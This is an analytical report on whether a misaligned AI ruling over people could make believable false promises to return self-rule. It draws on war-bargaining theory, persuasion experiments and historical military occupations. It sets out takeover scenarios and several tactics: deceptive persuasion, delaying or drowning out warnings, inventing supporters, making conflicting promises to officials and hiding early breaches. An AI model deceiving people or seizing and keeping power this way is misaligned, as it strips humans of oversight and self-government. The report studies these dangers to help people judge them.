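# Could a misaligned AI make believable false promises to restore human self-rule?

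## The promise, the situation in which it would be made, and the commitment problem

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and the public did not intend and would reject. If such a system became more powerful than human governments, it might say that its dominance was temporary and promise to restore human self-rule, meaning people's ability to make and enforce collective decisions, including decisions about the AI. People would then have to decide whether to cooperate and wait or to resist while they still could, and a wrong choice either way might be very hard to undo.

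No AI system rules people today, and no published study seems to examine a promise by one to restore human self-rule. The closest work comes from political scientists who study why wars happen, historians of military occupation, and researchers who ask whether people could make deals with AI systems that are still weak. Applying this work to an AI that already rules means extrapolating, and some of the extrapolations are less well supported than others.

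### Ruling while still needing people

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it. The system tries things, people or other software score the results, and training shifts the system towards whatever scored well. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that a system that loses points for bad behaviour may learn to behave well, or may learn to avoid only the bad behaviour that people are likely to detect. He thought it was unclear which outcome training would produce, and the two could look the same from the outside for a long time.

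Christiano also expects people to depend on AI systems before anything goes wrong. In the scenario he finds most likely, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most software, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, all with human consent. He thinks that if those systems then acted together against people, they would probably succeed. In this report, a "controlling AI" is a misaligned AI with enough power to overrule human governments on most matters.

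Overruling governments would be easier for an AI than doing without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how far apart the two are. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems with enough mines, chip plants, power stations and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10 percent and his median at fifty years. He argues that robot hands cannot match human touch, that machines break down too often, and that some of the know-how in chip plants exists only in the heads of the staff. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI systems on that know-how, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by experiment.

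Despite his long timeline, Lee thinks an AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions a decade or more before robots can cheaply do everything people do. People wearing cameras and earpieces would carry out those decisions. He guesses that this would take tens of millions of people, spread over every mine and cable route on Earth, and he doubts that they would put up with it. The AI would then need a way to keep them working, and promising to restore human self-rule is one option.

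Fear of resistance is the other form of dependence. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman explained to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that has taken over its own servers can refuse orders, but people can still physically destroy those servers. They keep that ability, through armed forces or access to the building, until the AI either has infrastructure that no longer relies on humans or controls human society.

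### When a promise is worth making

A promise to return power is useful to a controlling AI only at certain stages. While its takeover is still secret, the AI has nothing to return, and making the promise would reveal the takeover. Shulman's account suggests that a hidden AI does better to stay silent because large server farms are few and easy to find, and people who believe all is well will go on building computers and robots for it.

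An AI that does not need human labour and cannot be harmed by human weapons would gain little from keeping humans patient. It might still make a promise because it meant it, and it would have the least reason to lie. But people could hardly tell that an AI was this powerful, since a weaker one would have reason to appear so.

There is a period between the two in which people know who rules and can still do damage. A promise made then can persuade people to work for the AI or hold off from resisting it and, above all, can gain it time. It can also split those who want to wait from those who want to fight. The period might last decades on Lee's view of robotics and only a few years on Cotra's. So if an AI in control makes a promise, that is weak evidence that it still needs something from people, and the first thing to find out is what it needs.

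### Believed promises and credible promises

A promise is believed if enough people act on it, whether or not they have good grounds for doing so. It is credible if the promiser's future position will give the promiser reason to keep it, and others can see that it will.

Whether people believe a promise is a separate question from whether the AI is likely to keep it. Exhausted people may act on a promise because the alternative is unbearable, or because the AI is very persuasive, but neither is evidence of what the AI will do in five years. People who have lost relatives in a takeover may also reject a promise that the AI would have every reason to keep. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a promise will probably be kept because most people accept it. It is also a mistake to argue that a false promise is harmless because nobody sensible would trust an AI, since the promise succeeds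 if enough people stop resisting.

### Fearon's account of war

The idea that best explains the difficulty comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things, so some division of what is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two parties must divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each between $30 and $70. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would do damage a to A and b to B (as fractions of the stake), both sides prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war.

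Fearon finds two main reasons why the parties may still miss such a deal. The first is private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by bluffing. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make and go back on without penalty. Fearon models a simple bargaining game in which one side announces how much it minds a war before the other makes a demand. He proves that, in the equilibria he examines, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because every type of speaker would choose whichever words got the best terms. His game concerns willingness to fight, but the logic carries over to a promise of self-rule, since an AI that meant to keep its word and an AI that meant to break it would both want to make the same promise. To convey information, a party needs a costly signal,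 which is an act whose burden an honest party would accept and a dishonest one would not.

His second reason is the commitment problem: the difficulty of striking a deal when one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. Here the parties may have no secrets at all. Fearon imagines a rising state whose chance of winning a war will go up from p₁ now to p₂ later. Once it is stronger, it will demand more, and its weaker rival will have to accept. The rival foresees this. Even if the rising state hands over everything in dispute today, the rival does better to fight now whenever

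δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with the present one, and b is the rival's cost of war, here measured against the value of the whole stake for one period. In words, a large enough expected fall in power, set against the cost of fighting, makes today's generosity worthless.

Fearon concludes that the declining side fears the peace it will have to live under later more than any future attack, and that it can fear this even if it understands the other side's motives perfectly. His example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack by Austria and Germany. But such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage whatever it had intended earlier. Proof of an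 AI's present sincerity, if anyone could obtain it, would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

He does identify one way out, which is for the rising power to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European states did roughly this when they "compensated" one another for territorial gains. But handing over a source of power can help the recipient demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns believed he would use the gain to press for more. The two countries went to war, though both apparently wished to avoid it.

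Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind all the commitment problems Fearon had described. He also warned against expecting better information to bring peace. As Britain grew surer of Hitler's aims during 1939, it learned that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate.

### Goldstein's application to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to conflict between people and AI systems. He considers AI with roughly human abilities that can act strategically and has goals that conflict with ours. He deliberately excludes much stronger systems, because models of bargaining would no more apply to them and us than they do to people and ants. An AI already in control may be too strong for his argument, which applies only while people can still hurt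 it or withhold something it needs.

Three of Goldstein's points bear on a promise. The first is that AI systems are hard to interpret, because their plans emerge from training and nobody designed them line by line. He counts this as an information problem because it makes the outcome of a war hard to predict. The point can be extended naturally to promises, since engineers who cannot tell how a system will pursue a goal will also struggle to tell whether it means what it says.

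Shifting power is another problem. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain strength as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and faster still if AI systems improve other AI systems. Gradual shifts may leave room for a series of bargains, but sudden ones are more dangerous. He adds that an off-switch is unusually hard to compromise on because a bargain over it is a bargain over a power shift. He has in mind people asking an AI to accept a switch. If a controlling AI instead promised to hand one over, people could not be sure that it would do so. The AI could not be sure that people would honour the agreed terms once they held the switch, so it might refuse to hand it over even if its promise had been sincere.

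His remaining point concerns focal points, which are conspicuous lines where opponents can stop without a treaty, such as a shoreline, a border or the first use of nuclear weapons. He illustrates their value with a game in which each side gets 0.4 from mutual restraint and 0.1 from all-out war, but restraint makes sense only for a side that expects it in return. Human enemies find such lines because they resemble each other and can answer in kind. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare. A promise of self-rule has a similar problem. Everyone can see whether a foreign army has gone home, but it is much less obvious when an AI that still routes the electricity has stopped governing. Without a visible point of breach, the promise would be easy to break gradually.

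### An invented example

An invented case gives these arguments something to work on. None of its numbers is an estimate of anything.

An AI runs the power grids, the communications networks and most automated factories. People keep some armed forces and have physical access to a third of the data centres. The AI promises full self-rule in five years, in four stages: local government first, then a national legislature and courts, then infrastructure, and finally an independent way to shut the AI down. Each stage is a "staged concession", a part of the handover that comes before the rest and that people can inspect.

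| Quantity (all illustrative) | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Worth of permanent control to the AI | 100 |
| Worth to the AI of an agreed return of power | 70 |
| Chance that human resistance succeeds now | 40 percent |
| Chance that it succeeds in five years | 15 percent |
| An informed observer's initial belief that the promise is honest | 20 percent |

An agreed return is worth as much as 70 to the AI because it would presumably keep something, such as its own survival and a share of resources. The gap of 30 is its incentive to break the promise. Whether the AI would act on that incentive also depends on what people could still do to it at the time.

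The fall from 40 to 15 percent comes from consolidation, in which a controlling party makes its power harder to reverse, here by having more robots, fewer indispensable workers and fewer data centres within human reach. In Fearon's terms, the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.85. If each period lasts five years and δ is 0.9 (another invented figure), the left side of his condition is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.165, while the right side is only a hundredth of b. People would do better to fight at once unless they would lose a large part of everything at stake by fighting. They might well lose that much, since the AI runs the grid that keeps hospitals and water pumps working, so the formula does not settle whether they should fight. It does show that kind treatment in the meantime could not make up for a drop this large.

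The observer's 20 percent refers to honesty in a narrow sense, meaning that the AI now intends to carry out all four stages. A promise that is honest in this sense may still not be credible, because the AI will face different odds when it decides in year five than when it made the promise in year one.

### The order of checks

Anyone judging such a promise should take the questions in a fixed order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For instance, carefully assessing the AI's present intentions is of little use if it will have overwhelming reason to change them.

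1. Find out what the AI still needs from people, or fears from them, and how long that will last.
2. Ask why people believe the promise, and set aside every reason that would be equally present if it were false.
3. Look at how earlier rulers who promised to restore self-rule behaved, and at what made some of them keep their word.
4. Work out whether the AI would gain by breaking the promise at each date on which it could, the last date above all.
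5. Establish what anyone can verify about its intentions, using tools that the AI does not control.
6. Look for a commitment device, an arrangement that removes the option of breaking the promise or makes breaking it expensive, and check that it would still work after five more years of consolidation.
7. Examine each staged concession for the power it actually moves into human hands, and ask whether the AI could take that power back.
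8. Track the chance of successful resistance throughout, and decide in advance how far it may fall before waiting costs more than acting.

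## Why people might believe the promise without good grounds

To act on a promise of self-rule, people may only have to go to work and leave the data centres alone. They might do that because a skilled persuader talked them into it, because they heard nothing to the contrary, because they badly wanted the promise to be true, or because the AI had served them well before it took power. All four reasons would be just as strong if the promise were false. Researchers have studied persuasion much more closely than the other three.

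### What AI persuaders can already do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, typically discussed it for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash bonuses and included winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional charity fundraisers.

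In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions 13.9 points further than the control conversation. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the fundraisers by 5.9. After coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers forced it to write as slowly and briefly as a person. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for the slowed version, and the researchers think this volume explains most of its advantage. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

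The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. When the researchers offered the donation group a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, they could no longer detect an effect on how much people gave. Fading might matter less to an AI in control, which could talk to people every day and might need their patience for only a few critical weeks. But it is not yet known whether repeated conversations sustain an effect.

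The experiments were very different from a promise made after a takeover. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, they had little at stake, and none of them thought the speaker had overthrown their government. So the results are good evidence that AI systems can argue well, but they are of very little use for estimating how many people would accept an argument from a conqueror.

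A false promise also requires the AI to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these effects could easily be chance. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points. Belief still rose because the AI could select and arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion. A controlling AI could do the same with a promise, for example by accurately reporting every council it had reopened while leaving out the powers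 it had kept.

One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell among the people who talked to it. Developers can therefore build a system that resists this use. But a misaligned AI that had already taken control would follow its own aims, so nobody could count on it to refuse.

### How well people detect lies

People who cannot check the AI's claims may try to judge its sincerity instead. They are poor at this even with other people. *Accuracy of deception judgments*, a 2006 review covering 24,483 judges, found that people without special aids or training classified 54 percent of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 percent of truths and only 47 percent of lies.

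The invented observer from the earlier example, who begins with a 20 percent belief that the promise is honest, can show how little such a judgement is worth. Suppose that this observer is as good a judge as the average person in the review. The observer would then accept 61 percent of honest promises and 53 percent of false ones. If the AI comes across as sincere, the belief should rise to

0.2 × 0.61 ÷ (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8 × 0.53) ≈ 0.22

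or 22 percent. If the AI comes across as deceptive, it should fall to about 17 percent. Asking a thousand other people would help less than it seems, since they would all be reacting to the same performance.

Chen and Houser (2016), in *Promises and lies*, had observers read handwritten messages from players in a trust game, in which one player has to rely on another's good faith. The observers could tell promises from empty talk, but not which promises the writers would keep. They also placed more trust in longer messages, which is a concern because an AI can produce a great deal of text.

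People might believe the promise partly because they look for the wrong signs of lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail*, a set of meta-analyses from 2011, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. A very capable AI would rarely seem incompetent, so this association would probably make people more likely to believe it. Knowing the signs better may not help much. In *I Told You So!*, published in 2026, people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising true statements but no better at recognising false ones.

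Software that checks text for signs of lying has also had trouble. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected* (2025), automated detectors did little better than chance on arguments that writers had made against their own beliefs, often using accurate facts. Even a good detector would help only if people listened to it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people who had its advice scored 0.76.

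Almost all of this research concerns human liars, and an AI's lies might be easier or harder to detect. Inspecting an AI's internal workings with tools it does not control is different from judging its words.

### Control of what people read and say

After each misleading conversation, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had deceived them and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory dropped by 19.2 points, to well below its level before the misleading conversation. The effect of the deception was easy to reverse when people were corrected straight away.

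A controlling AI that ran the communications networks could make warnings about its promise ineffective without silencing everyone. It could delay a warning until it was too late to act, show it to few people, or surround it with so many forgeries that nobody knew which warning to trust. People could still meet in person and print leaflets, but they would be slower than the AI and would have trouble finding out what was happening in other cities.

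Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its targets, and that how often people see a message can matter more than how convincing it is. An AI that controlled the networks, and so supplied everyone's news and messages, could also reach people and repeat its promise much more easily.

The AI could also distort what people think others believe. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Three of the four AI models raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, yet the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 percentage points. If a promise of self-rule worked in the same way, the AI could not rely on the people it persuaded to promote the promise publicly. But it could make agreement look widespread by inventing supporters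 or hiding critics, and people who privately doubted the promise might each think they were alone.

### Earlier service and the wish for good news

Long before any takeover, people may have relied on the AI for medical advice, wages and electricity. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, presents a theoretical model in which users who find most of an AI's answers good enough keep delegating to it, and reconsider only when they notice errors. When many people do this without checking, shared standards of verification decline. The public would then be out of practice at checking claims when the AI promised to restore self-rule.

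Some experimental evidence suggests that consistent behaviour wins cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better by cooperating over time. When players could exchange messages, they cooperated with an AI at least as much as with another person. The AI proposed a simple rule and kept to it. The results also suggest that people feel bound by promises they make to a machine. If a controlling AI asked humans to pledge not to resist in return for a pledge of its own, they might keep their side even if the AI broke its promise.

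However, good service is weak evidence that the AI will keep this promise. As Christiano pointed out, a system may learn to behave well only where people are likely to catch it misbehaving. A decade of accurate medical advice shows how the AI acted while people could still correct it or switch it off, but it is much weaker evidence of what the AI will do when it would lose a great deal by giving up power.

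Familiarity with AI may not produce trust. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more persuaded by it, whichever side it argued, but that frequent users were less persuaded. Perhaps frequent users had seen it make more mistakes.

The wish for good news is harder to document, and none of these experiments tests it directly, but it could plausibly be strong here. Hila reviews the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a large group have little incentive to contribute to a shared benefit, since each contribution hardly changes the result. Similarly, one person's resistance to a controlling AI would rarely settle the outcome but could easily get that person killed. Believing the promise would let people stay safe without feeling that they had given up. Each person would have little to gain from examining that belief, although the whole population might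 lose everything if it were wrong.

### The case that people would not believe it

A promise to return self-rule reminds everyone that the AI took it away. In most persuasion experiments, listeners have no grievance against the speaker, but here many people would have lost relatives, property or a government they had voted for, and they would know exactly why the AI wanted them calm.

Experiments on warnings suggest that this knowledge would make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two studies with 3,208 Americans, who each talked to an AI that was trying to change their mind on a political question. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that AI systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. The warnings cut the change in opinion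 by about 48 percent. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a similar result in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. Participants who received no notice moved 12.6 points towards its position. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference, since nearly everyone already knew. But when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) shows that earlier research on labels had mixed results. Two later experiments, this one and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), found no benefit from labels. They suggest that people discount a message when they learn what its source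 is trying to do, but that learning the source is an AI has little effect. After a takeover, people would know both that the promise came from an AI and what the AI was trying to do.

If reading one paragraph can halve an AI's influence, living through a takeover might remove most of what is left. The public is also already wary of AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 percent said it made them more excited than concerned. In Pew's earlier surveys, the concerned share was 37 percent in 2021 and 50 percent or more in every year since 2023.

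This is a strong case against expecting large numbers of people to believe the promise, especially after a sudden and violent takeover. The case is weaker if the AI gained control gradually and people consented to most of the steps, as in the scenario Christiano finds most likely. They might then remember no clear moment of betrayal, and many might not see the AI as an enemy.

The figures are also consistent with many people believing the promise. Participants who had read the chatbot's secret instructions still moved by about six points. Jeffrey Gottfried, an associate director of research at Pew, said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026) that Americans increasingly use chatbots while remaining highly sceptical of them. Both warning experiments dealt with ordinary political issues, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently elsewhere. A claim that frightened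 people want to believe could be one such case.

Distrust would not make people better judges either, since they might also reject an honest offer. Warnings are most useful if they help people tell good evidence from bad, and these experiments did not test whether warnings do that.

### How few people need to believe it

The promise could prevent a revolt even if most people rejected it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join.

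If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them will join a revolt. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, the person with threshold 1 sees one rebel and joins, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rebels, so the revolt would end with one participant. The two crowds have almost identical attitudes and would be hard to tell apart in a survey.

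A promise could raise thresholds by making it seem less urgent to act. To stop the revolt in Granovetter's crowd, the AI would need to make just one person slightly more hesitant. That person would only have to think it worth waiting another week, even if they didn't believe the promise. Control of information could also stop the revolt, without persuading anyone. If the AI hid the first rebel from everyone else, the person with threshold 1 would see no one acting and stay at home.

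Real crowds are usually less fragile than this example. Suppose instead that two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. All 100 still join if one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2. If the two who would act alone cannot be dissuaded, the AI has to raise the thresholds of four others, those at 1 and 2, to stop the revolt at those two. That is still very few people out of 100, but the AI would have to identify them.

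In the model, a small change in thresholds can start a revolt as well as stop one, so a single broken commitment that everyone could see might be enough to start one. An AI relying on a false promise would therefore have good reason to hide its first breaches.

### Promises to officials and other intermediaries

Some people matter more than others, although Granovetter's model of a crowd counts everyone equally. Hila notes that people may give more weight to the choices of certain others when deciding whether to join in. A general, a union leader or a well-known doctor could influence thousands of people's thresholds at once. Other people matter because of what they physically control. In the invented example, humans have access to a third of the data centres, and a few hundred guards, engineers and commanders might decide whether anyone uses that access.

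The AI could make different promises to different people. It might tell a mayor that local government would return first and tell an army officer that the new state would need experienced commanders. If it also controlled their communications, they might not discover that it had promised the same post to more than one of them.

Officials could also pass on the promise themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A controlling AI could therefore persuade those trusted people first. Many of them would have decent reasons to cooperate, such as keeping a hospital open until the handover, and a promise that the arrangement was temporary would help them justify cooperating to their neighbours and themselves.

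Intermediaries may be hard to win over, because they often know more than the public about what the AI can and cannot do without them, and they may be able to demand something in return. No experiment has tested how officials respond to private offers from an AI that has taken power. If a respected official vouches for the promise, people have reason to ask what the official has seen that others have not, and what the AI has offered the official.

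## What past promises of restored self-rule show

No AI has handed power back to people, so the closest precedents are governments that took over foreign territory and said they would leave. Some left within a few years, some stayed for decades, and others annexed the country whose independence they had guaranteed.

### Edelstein's 24 occupations

*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) compares 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, drawn from a standard database of wars and other historical records. It includes only cases in which the occupier claimed no permanent right to the territory and intended, at the outset, to return it to a local government. This rule excludes annexations and colonies, as well as German rule in France during the Second World War, Soviet control of Eastern Europe after it, and the French mandates in Syria and Lebanon, where France had pledged independence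 but wanted to stay.

He called an occupation a success if it protected the occupier's interests well after it ended, at a cost that the gains justified. On that test 7 succeeded, 4 had mixed results and 13 failed. (His later book on the subject, according to the Cato Institute's page on *Occupational Hazards*, uses 26 cases.)

Edelstein thinks an occupation does better if the population needs help with rebuilding, if both sides fear the same outside enemy, and if the occupier can make a credible promise to leave. He rated every case on all three. The middle column below gives his results by how credible the promise was. The right-hand column, calculated from his case list, leaves out the seven occupations in which both sides feared the same outside enemy.

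| Promise to leave | All 24 cases (success / mixed / failure) | The 17 without a shared outside threat |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Partly credible | 3 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Not credible | 0 / 2 / 10 | 0 / 1 / 10 |

Credible promises look very effective in the middle column but much less so in the right-hand one. Six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when occupier and occupied had a common enemy. The seventh was the occupation of France after Napoleon. In the remaining 17 cases, credible promises still went with better results, but only three of these cases had credible promises, too few to support much of a conclusion. Edelstein adds that credibility is partly an effect of success, because people are more inclined to trust an occupier when the occupation is going well.

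Edelstein's definition of success is also a poor guide to whether people regained self-rule. After the First World War the Allies agreed to occupy the Rhineland for fifteen years, and the last French troops left early, in June 1930. Edelstein codes this as a failure because Germany became a threat again. The League of Nations administered the Saar until a plebiscite in 1935, as planned. The inhabitants voted to rejoin Germany, which by then was a danger to its neighbours, and he codes the case as mixed. He codes the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because it left behind a communist ally.

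The dates of the occupations show more directly whether occupiers left. The six occupations with a credible promise lasted a median of eight and a half years. Of the twelve without one, eleven had ended by the time Edelstein wrote, after a median of ten years. So occupiers who made no credible promise usually left too, and not much later, although the occupation of Egypt lasted 72 years.

Edelstein chose only occupiers that meant to leave, so his data cover honest promises that people had reason to doubt. The data don't show that rulers generally keep promises of self-rule, or how often such promises are false.

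### Four ways to signal withdrawal

Even an occupier that really intends to go has trouble proving it. Edelstein examines four ways of trying.

One is to set a deadline. He thinks deadlines usually fail, because an occupier in firm control may face no penalty for missing one, except perhaps from its own voters. A deadline that people do believe can encourage the occupier's opponents to wait it out. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia required an international force to withdraw within twelve months. Former enemies used the time to prepare for more fighting, and foreign troops were still there in 2004. The five-year deadline in the invented example also lacks a stated penalty for the AI if it misses the date.

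An occupier can also rule indirectly, by appointing local people to government posts. This may reassure the population that they will run their own affairs, or everybody may regard the officials as puppets. The United States governed Japan largely through existing Japanese institutions and its own zone of Germany largely through Americans, and both occupations went well. In Haiti, during the American occupation of 1915 to 1934, indirect rule was a sham. Smedley Butler, a colonel in the US Marines, described an election in which the organisers found 400 people willing to vote for the approved candidate, gave them five minutes' notice that the polls were open, and closed the polls once they had voted. Edelstein concludes that the choice between direct and indirect rule matters little for credibility. An AI that appointed human ministers or held elections would likewise prove little about its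 plans.

Sharing the occupation with other countries is somewhat better. A coalition is less likely to want an empire, and each member's ability to stay may depend on the others. The French leader Georges Clemenceau insisted on a joint occupation of the Rhineland to reassure Germans and other states that France was not expanding. Nine of the 24 occupations involved several powers or had the backing of an international body. Of those nine, four succeeded, two had mixed results and three failed. Partners may disagree about what the occupation is for, as Britain, France and the United States did in the Rhineland. A very strong state may also ignore its partners and stay.

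Edelstein considers the remaining method more promising. The occupier sets no date but returns control gradually, as long as the population cooperates. People gain something from each step, so they have a reason to keep the process going. But each side must trust the other to continue, which is hard because they have usually just fought a war.

### Italy, Germany and Japan

After Italy surrendered in 1943, the Allies handed areas in the south back to Italian authorities as their armies moved north, provided that Italians helped to remove fascists from public life and did not resist the advancing troops. People in the north could judge from what had happened in the south what the Allies would do when they arrived.

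The policy also suited the Allies, because keeping the south under military government would have been a burden while they were still fighting Germany. Julius Holmes, an American general involved in the occupation, added that they could make "political capital" out of the policy. The Allies' self-interest helps to explain why the promise was credible, since Italians could believe it without assuming that the Allies were generous.

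In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, which set the terms for Japan's surrender, the Allies promised to withdraw their occupying forces once they had achieved their objectives and the Japanese people had freely established a peaceful and responsible government. The declaration gave no date for withdrawal and named no independent judge of whether the conditions had been met. A separate agreement on Germany, reached at Potsdam the following month, provided for elected local councils but postponed any central government.

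Edelstein treats the United States' early decisions to keep Japan's emperor and introduce a new constitution as signs that it meant to leave. American leaders expected to stay two or three years, but they stayed nearly seven. From about 1947 they largely dropped their original aims of democratisation and demilitarisation, purged communist officials, and increasingly treated Japan as an asset against the Soviet Union. Many Japanese who had welcomed the occupation became disillusioned. Edelstein rates the American promise as only partly credible. The United States restored self-government to most of Japan in 1952, but kept the Ryukyu Islands, which it valued for their location, until 1972.

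West Germany became a state in 1949, but Edelstein dates the end of the occupation to 1952. In between, the Western powers kept significant control over its foreign and military policy. In both West Germany and Japan, the occupiers first returned the powers they cared least about. Early steps like these are weak evidence about whether an occupier will return the powers it cares about more.

Fear of the Soviet Union made these delays easier to accept. John McCloy, who headed the American administration in West Germany from 1949, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, but met more criticism elsewhere in the country. The Japanese prime minister Yoshida Shigeru wrote that his people should be grateful to the American commander for keeping Soviet forces out of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Edelstein notes that the gratitude may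 have been unwarranted, because Stalin seems to have already conceded Japan to the United States. If so, a mostly imaginary threat still helped to keep an occupied country patient, and an AI that controlled the news might invent a threat to do the same.

### Britain in Egypt

British warships bombarded Alexandria in July 1882, and British troops then occupied Egypt to put down a rebellion. According to the *Report of the Special Mission to Egypt under Lord Milner* (Qatar Digital Library), Britain declared at the time that it would leave once it had restored order and made foreign residents and their property safe. The prime minister, William Gladstone, said that an indefinite occupation would go against his government's principles and its pledge to Europe. By one count that Edelstein cites, the British government declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it intended to leave. He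 dates the full withdrawal to 1954.

Members of Parliament later reviewed the wording of these promises in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Egyptian Affairs*. A minister had at first accepted an estimate that British troops might have to remain for six months. When a member later asked whether the policy had changed, Gladstone said Britain wanted to leave a "stable" state of affairs in Egypt, and all the promises that followed used that word. This turned a short task into one with no clear end. The British government decided what counted as stable, and the British presence strengthened a nationalist movement that made Egypt look less stable to Britain.

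Britain's promise to Egypt, like the Allies' promise to Italy, depended on conditions. But the Allies gave Italians control of territory while the war was still going on. In Egypt, the British governed through local officials but tightened their control when a more nationalist ruler, Abbas II, came to power in 1892. They also limited higher education to slow the growth of nationalism.

Edelstein's account suggests that the early promises were sincere. Some later ones were insincere. In a thesis on the prime minister Lord Salisbury, Abdullah Nasir Al-Subaiy finds that Salisbury suggested in diplomatic statements that Britain might withdraw under certain conditions, while intending it to stay indefinitely. Evelyn Baring, who ran the occupation as consul general, joked in 1890 that many people arrived in Egypt with "evacuation on the brain" and that every one of them had been cured. Someone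 who correctly judged Gladstone to be honest in 1882, and so expected Britain to withdraw as promised, would still have been wrong.

Much of the pressure to keep the promise came from other powers. Lutsky writes in *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (1969) that French and Turkish diplomats repeatedly raised the promise after 1887 and received verbal assurances. In 1904 Britain and France settled their quarrels over Egypt and other places, and the occupation lost its most important foreign critic.

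Questions in Parliament also achieved little. When a member asked whether the government would carry out its promise to leave Egypt, a minister replied that Egypt was a tributary state of the Turkish Empire under British military occupation (Hansard, 1902). Eight years later another member asked whether the declarations of 1883 were now void, and the foreign secretary referred him to an earlier speech (Hansard, 1910). Britain declared Egypt an independent sovereign state in 1922, as the National Archives' *100 years ago* recounts, but British troops stayed.

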